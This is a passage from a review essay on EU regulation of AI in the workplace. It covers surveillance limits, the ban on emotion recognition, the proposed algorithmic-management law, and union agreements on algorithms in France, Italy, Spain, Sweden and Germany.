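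As a result, a worker injured by a robot is better protected than one whom a program wrongly marks as unreliable. The product rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but a worker who loses a promotion has to turn to data-protection, equality or employment law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell wanted to combine the EU's AI rules into a coherent whole, but one of the main parts is now missing.

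### When monitoring becomes surveillance

Ponce Del Castillo and Molè accept that employers have a right to check on work, but they want the law to distinguish this from surveillance, which they describe as intrusive, data-intensive and invisible to the people it targets. Modern tools can record heart rate, posture, signs of boredom and the contents of emails.

Ponce Del Castillo and Molè use tests from the European Court of Human Rights to distinguish legitimate monitoring from surveillance. The Court asks whether a measure suits a legitimate aim and whether a less intrusive one would be enough. It has accepted GPS tracking to stop the misuse of a company car, and cameras to catch thieves in shops. It has ruled against employers who read an engineer's private messages or filmed lecturers in their auditoriums. Ponce Del Castillo and Molè argue that surveillance often fails these tests and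 so goes beyond the employer's legitimate power to monitor.

Courts already apply these tests, so it isn't obvious what a new legal category would add. The three features also don't settle a case by themselves. The Court accepted hidden cameras in two of the theft cases, although they were invisible to the workers. The distinction would be most useful against an employer who collects everything and looks for a purpose afterwards, because that employer couldn't say what aim the measure suits. The rules could still be clearer. Pape notes that the GDPR leaves open whether, and under which conditions, some forms of employee monitoring are allowed.

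Vendors sell cameras and sensors that they say can spot unsafe behaviour. Ponce Del Castillo and Molè accept that such systems could help manage risks, but worry that employers will use them instead of talking to workers about hazards, and will blame workers who ignore a system's advice. They also point out that workers' consent is generally not a valid legal basis for processing this kind of data, even though some vendors rely on it.

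Existing law can have real consequences when an authority decides to enforce it. Italy's data-protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, after investigators found that its app tracked couriers' location continuously and gave them a hidden score. The authority fined the company another 5 million euros in November 2024, so the first fine evidently hadn't solved the problem. The chapter's other big example is Amazon's French warehouses, which flagged workers for shelving items less than 1.25 seconds apart or for being idle for ten minutes. The chapter reports a request for a 170 million euro fine, but this was out of date when the book appeared, because the French authority had announced a fine of 32 million euros in January 2024.

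The EU has not adopted a general legal definition of worker surveillance since then. Its clearest new limits on what data employers may collect are in the platform directive, but those limits don't protect office workers or nurses.

### Software that reads emotions

Pasquale argues for regulating affective computing at work, meaning software that attributes emotions to people or manipulates them. Guglielmetti quotes Parliament's 2023 amendments, which justified a ban on the scientific grounds that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that no facial expression or pulse rate corresponds to only one emotion. A call-centre worker could lose a bonus for sounding irritable when they were only tired. Accurate software could still do harm, because an employer who knows exactly when someone is anxious can more easily put pressure on them.

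Since 2 February 2025, the final AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Workers gained more from this ban than from most of the Act's other provisions. The Commission's original proposal would only have required that people be told about such systems. The Omnibus left the ban in place.

The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work still has sizeable gaps. The Act doesn't count pain or fatigue as emotions, so an employer may use a camera to detect a drowsy driver. That seems right to me, but the safety exception also gives vendors a reason to describe a stress monitor as safety equipment. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that looks for frustration in employees' emails therefore falls outside it, though the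 platform directive's rule on emotional data would apply if a delivery platform used such software on its couriers. The Act bans manipulation separately, and only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

### The argument over another law

Most employees don't work for platforms, and the AI Act doesn't cover software too simple to meet its definition of AI. Parliament therefore called in December 2025 for a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The Commission has promised a legislative act in response, once it has consulted employers and unions, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas in the planned act.

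Such software is already common in ordinary firms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies in the EU used AI or algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want risk assessments before and during use, bans on intrusive surveillance, independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems.

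Employers are wary, and BusinessEurope, their main EU lobby, has warned that excessive regulation of job quality in general could harm competitiveness, as Pape reports. Overlap between laws is also a reasonable concern. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data, and the AI Act will add its own duties in December 2027. A third law could make a small firm assess the same scheduling tool again under slightly different rules. The Commission seems to take this concern seriously, since it may use the new act to cut paperwork and clarify how the rules fit together. Employers can also fairly say that nobody knows how well the AI Act's workplace rules will work, because they don't apply yet.

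But data-protection law wasn't designed to cover all of this. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. Guglielmetti's chapter quotes a clearer example from the legal scholars Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Anna Thomas. If a company uses anonymous supply-chain data to decide to relocate a whole team, the GDPR may not require any assessment, because the company hasn't processed personal data. I find this convincing evidence of a gap. The overlap is a good reason to let employers do one assessment that satisfies all the laws, but not a reason to leave pace, pay and shifts out of it.

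Waiting also has a drawback, because these laws take so long. The Commission proposed the platform directive in December 2021, and five years later 23 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for applying it. The Quality Jobs Act is at a much earlier stage. At the end of November 2026, Commission Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. Parliament and the member states would then still have to agree on it. The Commission had not yet confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*.

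## How can workers and unions shape AI systems, and what have they achieved?

Most of the EU's rules for AI at work aim to prevent harm, which Hondrich and Mollen regard as a baseline. The AI Act may keep the most dangerous products off the market, but a works council can't learn from it how a scoring or scheduling system reaches its decisions. Hondrich and Mollen want employees to shape these systems in their own interest and to share in the benefits.

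The machine learning pipeline is the series of steps in which developers build and maintain a model that learns its rules from data. People make choices at every step, so employees' representatives can use the pipeline to ask about each one.

### One performance score, five stages

Suppose a company wants software that scores the performance of its office staff. In the first stage, problem definition, representatives should ask what the score is for and whether a manager or the software will make the final decision. They should get the answers in writing, because employers often find new uses for a system they already have. A model can predict good performance from anything that tends to accompany it. If managers later use the model to decide how to improve performance, they need to know the causes, which it wasn't built to find.

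The second stage is choosing the data. If the software counts messages between colleagues, two people who sit opposite each other and talk will look as if they never cooperate. If it counts keystrokes, someone doing a task away from the screen will look idle. Gould describes this measurement problem, and staff can help solve it because they know what work the data misses. Representatives can ask for a data sheet, which documents what a dataset contains, and for fairness metrics, which compare how the system treats different groups.

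During model training, the software looks for patterns that link the data to good performance. Some useful patterns are also harmful. Working late, for example, might help to predict output but also count against parents. Representatives should ask for tests for such bias. They can also argue for a model that people can understand, even if another would be more accurate, because otherwise a worker with a low score may never get a proper explanation.

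Models usually perform worse on real data than on the data they learned from, so the fourth stage, deployment, needs close attention. Staff should be able to report errors and get them corrected. Managers also need rules for using the scores, because they may otherwise add their own bias by acting on some scores and ignoring others.

The last stage, retraining, updates the model as the workplace changes. If people with high scores get the best projects and therefore achieve more, retraining the model on those results will reinforce its earlier scores, and the favoured group's lead can grow with each retraining. Hondrich and Mollen therefore want oversight to continue for as long as the system is in use, and workers to have a way to seek redress.

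The chapter describes its method as an ideal scenario. Employers disclose too little, and worker representatives lack experience and have too little legal support. Representatives would need training and help from outside machine-learning experts. The chapter gives no example of a company that has tried the method.

Another difficulty is that many employers buy AI tools after the supplier has chosen the data and trained the model. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), Birte Dedden of UNI Europa, the European federation of service-sector unions, complains that companies buy off-the-shelf AI tools without asking whether they are useful or safe. A works council can still question a tool's purpose and set conditions for its deployment, but it has little chance of influencing the training of a general-purpose chatbot.

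### What makes a job good

Pot argues that the quality of work depends more on how managers organise it and how much say workers have than on the technology. At the Dutch bicycle maker Gazelle, assembly workers do tasks that take at most 90 seconds. At Koga, one person assembles a whole bicycle, although both factories can in principle use the same technology. The example shows that managers can choose how to organise the work, but Pot doesn't give the factories' costs or output, which an employer would want to know before copying Koga.

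Pot's criteria for good work go well beyond pay and a secure contract. Workers should prepare and support their tasks as well as carry them out, have a mix of easy and difficult work, and control their pace and methods. They should understand the algorithms that affect them, and employers should not track their performance or movements in real time. Pot prefers objective criteria like these to job satisfaction, because satisfaction depends partly on what people have come to expect.

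By these criteria, AI can improve a job or make it worse. Pot cites 11 European case studies of automation and AI, most of which found that workers did less dirty, dull or dangerous work and more creative tasks. Danish research found that AI could increase workers' skills or reduce their control over their pace and methods. In warehouses, headsets that tell workers which item to pick raise productivity but make tasks shorter and more intense.

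Mandinaud and Ponce Del Castillo see the same ambivalence in safety technology. A monitoring system can warn of danger, but it can also draw attention away from hazards it can't detect. They list risks including security breaches, surveillance, discrimination, stress and muscular disorders. They intend the list to guide risk assessment, but don't estimate how common or serious each risk is.

The book cites an OECD survey of workers who use AI in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. About 80 per cent said AI had improved their performance, and about 55 per cent said it had improved their mental health. Somewhat under half thought it had made their managers fairer. These figures reflect users' own impressions and provide little evidence about people who lost their jobs to AI.

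Pot expects more from cooperation between employers and workers than from legislation, and cites a European survey in which companies with good jobs and high employee involvement did best on both well-being and performance. But the survey relied on interviews with managers, and successful companies may find it easier to offer good jobs.

### Four countries compared

The four national chapters deal with what unions have actually obtained. They contain more evidence about rights and agreements than about effects.

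| Country | Main legal basis | Who bargains | Provisions on algorithms | Evidence | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Consultation of the works council, with a right to an expert | Unions and works councils in companies | Company charters; proposals for a register and regular reviews | Company cases and a project with about 40 participants | A charter at one employer after three years |
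| Italy | Duty to inform workers and unions about automated systems (2022) | Unions with sector associations and companies | Ban on secret monitoring in call centres; no union control over couriers' apps | Texts of agreements | No measured effect |
| Spain | Representatives' right to information about algorithms (2021) | Unions with the banking association and Just Eat | Checks for discrimination; a joint algorithm committee | Two agreements and accounts from union officials | Very little by January 2024 |
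| Sweden | Duty to inform and negotiate before major changes | Unions with sector associations and companies | Limits on the use of location data in a mine | 26 interviews at the mine, plus other case studies | Unions secured privacy limits on the system |

French worker representatives have useful consultation rights, and a court in Pontoise strengthened them in April 2022. It ruled that a works council can call in an expert on a new AI system even if nobody has identified an effect on working conditions. But Chagny and Blanc report that employers often leave representatives out of decisions about the technology itself. At Pôle Emploi, the public employment service, it took six months in 2019 for the works council to debate a tool that would help advisers answer emails, and six of the seven unions then refused to vote. In 2022, the service adopted an ethical charter that one of the unions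 had demanded.

A single consultation doesn't suit software that keeps changing. Chagny and Blanc therefore propose a register of the AI systems a company uses, an ethics committee that includes employee representatives, and a review clause that brings the parties back together under conditions agreed in advance. A government-sponsored roadmap included all three. The proposals came from a project that Blanc's union coordinated and Chagny's institute joined, and the chapter gives no example of a company that has tested them.

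Spain has the strongest right to information of the four. Since 2021, companies of all kinds have had to tell worker representatives about the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect hiring, working conditions or job security. Rodríguez Fernández takes this to include the variables and how much each one counts, but not the source code. As a result, an employer may have to explain a decision made with the help of software more fully than one made by a manager alone, because a manager's reasoning can't be inspected directly.

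Two Spanish agreements go further than the law. The banking agreement of January 2021 requires an assessment of whether algorithmic decisions discriminate. Just Eat's agreement of December 2021 excludes data such as sex and nationality from its delivery algorithm and sets up a committee where the two unions can question the person who supervises the system. By January 2024 the committee had not started work because elections for worker representatives at the company had not finished. The banking unions had also made little progress because high inflation had led them to concentrate on pay.

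Just Eat signed an agreement in Italy nine months before the Spanish one, and kept Italian unions out of discussions about algorithmic management. Between the two agreements, Spain introduced its right to information, which probably helped the Spanish unions.

Guaglianone finds that Italian courier agreements regulate pay and conditions but don't give unions control over the apps. Unions won more in call centres. The telecoms companies Wind and TIM introduced Afiniti, software that matches callers with the agents likely to suit them best. The unions feared that it would secretly monitor staff. Under their agreements with the companies, the system identifies agents only by a code and can't produce reports on individuals. The unions can propose improvements and can end the agreements if the parties fail to solve a serious problem. Guaglianone analyses the texts of the agreements but doesn't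 investigate whether the companies have kept to them.

The clearest practical success is at Boliden, a Swedish mining company. Bender and a colleague interviewed 26 union and employer representatives there. Boliden wanted a wifi system to locate workers in tunnels a kilometre underground. The unions insisted that the data be anonymous and that only designated supervisors could identify a worker, and only in an emergency such as a fire. The company also can't use the data to calculate productivity or pay.

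The Boliden unions had bargaining power because the company also wanted to run semi-automated vehicles at night and needed their consent to depart from the rules on working hours. About 70 per cent of Swedish workers belong to a union, so the result may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Bender doesn't report what happened to accident rates or stress.

### Is it necessary to open the black box?

Swedish unions bargain over what an employer may do with an AI system and rarely ask to see its code or training data. One representative interviewed for a study that Bender cites said, "I don't care what is going on inside the black box." The representative cared that the software worked and was easy to use. Hondrich and Mollen, by contrast, want representatives to influence the data and the training.

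The Swedish approach needs less expertise and works well for location tracking or night shifts, where the union can decide which uses to forbid. It works less well for a biased promotion score, because each worker sees only their own result. The Spanish banking agreement is a sensible middle way for such scores, since an employer can compare results for men and women without giving the union any code.

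Software updates are a problem for both approaches, because a series of small changes can add up to a very different system without any single change triggering a duty to negotiate. A review clause like the French one would help, especially if it also set fixed dates.

At Boliden and in the Italian call centres, the unions accepted monitoring technology in return for limits on its use. That may be a good bargain, but it makes the number of such agreements a poor measure of how much surveillance unions have prevented.

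### More agreements, but little enforcement

Few unions had agreements on AI when the book appeared, but such agreements have since become more common. In 2024 the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published a survey of 148 representatives of UNI Europa's member unions in 32 countries. According to Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), only 20 per cent of the unions had an agreement on AI, while 42 per cent were discussing or negotiating the subject.

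Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, also reports a French study that found 242 company agreements mentioning AI. The share of agreements mentioning AI doubled between 2018 and 2023, but a mention may be no more than a promise of training. In Spain, 110 of 1,773 collective agreements regulated the introduction of new technology in 2023, and fewer may have had specific rules on AI.

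Dedden told WageIndicator that the Spanish national framework agreement requires all new collective agreements to include provisions on AI or digitalisation. But Eurofound says that unions and employers only called for bargaining on AI and issued recommendations.

The most detailed recent figures come from Germany. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on surveys of 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all of which had works councils. The number with a specific AI agreement rose from four to 31. Among the 160 companies surveyed in both years, it rose from two to 12, so the increase wasn't just due to surveying different firms. But most of the 233 works councils interviewed in 2025 had no such agreement.

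The share of German works councils that said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use also rose, from 25 to 37 per cent. But access to outside advice got worse, and only 17 per cent had used their legal right to an expert at the company's expense. Just 35 per cent said they took part in planning new technology, the stage at which Hondrich and Mollen's first questions need answers.

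There is less evidence on whether consultation changes the result. In the 2024 survey, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack found that employees accepted AI more readily where they and their works council had been involved. This is only a correlation, and managers who consult may also choose less intrusive systems. Acceptance does not prove that the work got better, either.

Comparing how companies with strong and weak works councils use the time AI saves would show more about the value of consultation than another count of agreements. Among managers who reported productivity gains from AI, 47 per cent said their company had used the gains to reduce work intensity and 40 per cent said it had used them to cut staff.

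Enforcement is weak even where agreements exist, and Spain's idle algorithm committee is one example. Tea Jarc of the ETUC told Euronews (2025) that enforcement is "very low" and often depends on employees asking managers how the company monitors them. Jarc also fears that many unions can't afford experts, and suggests sharing them across borders.

### The workers whom bargaining doesn't reach

Many workers have no collective agreement, which is an obvious objection to relying on unions. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts coverage in 2023 at 100 per cent in Italy, 91.8 per cent in Spain and 88 per cent in Sweden, but 49.5 per cent in Germany and 11.6 per cent in Poland. France supplied no data. At least three of the book's four cases therefore come from countries where collective bargaining is unusually widespread.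 Even in those countries, an agreement can cover a worker's pay without mentioning software.

Small firms are another gap. Guaglianone reports that 59 per cent of large Italian companies had started AI projects in 2021, compared with 6 per cent of small and medium-sized ones, so bargaining with large companies then covered much of the problem. It covers less now because smaller employers clearly use such software too. Aloisi and De Stefano give a figure of 42 per cent for smaller EU firms in 2026, though it includes other algorithmic management as well as AI and isn't directly comparable with the Italian figures.

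Companies can also keep workers outside a collective agreement by having another firm employ them. The delivery platform Foodora signed an agreement with the Swedish transport union in 2021, but some of its couriers turned out to work for a separate firm, Pay Salary. When one of these couriers demanded a permanent job after two years, the Labour Court accepted Foodora's argument that it was not the employer.

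Rodríguez Fernández replies that traditional unions can represent new groups of workers, as they did at Just Eat, although the company had already accepted that its couriers were employees. Pot points to couriers and online microworkers who organised without a traditional union, helped by communities where they could share complaints and by local traditions of activism. Couriers have even logged out of an app together, much as factory workers once stopped the machines. Such action can put pressure on a company, but it doesn't give workers a right to know how the app treats them.

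A newer Danish agreement, the 2024 deal between the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F, deals with some of these problems. Under it, all the cleaners are employees, and the company must explain and take responsibility for its algorithm's decisions. A link on the platform leads to an online "clubhouse", where cleaners who rarely meet can get advice and elect representatives without the employer watching. It's a good model, but only for platforms willing to negotiate.

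Mandinaud and Ponce Del Castillo conclude that AI at work will need further legislation. The Spanish law shows why the design of such legislation matters. It applies to every company but gives the right to information to worker representatives, so workers without representatives must rely on their individual rights under data-protection law.
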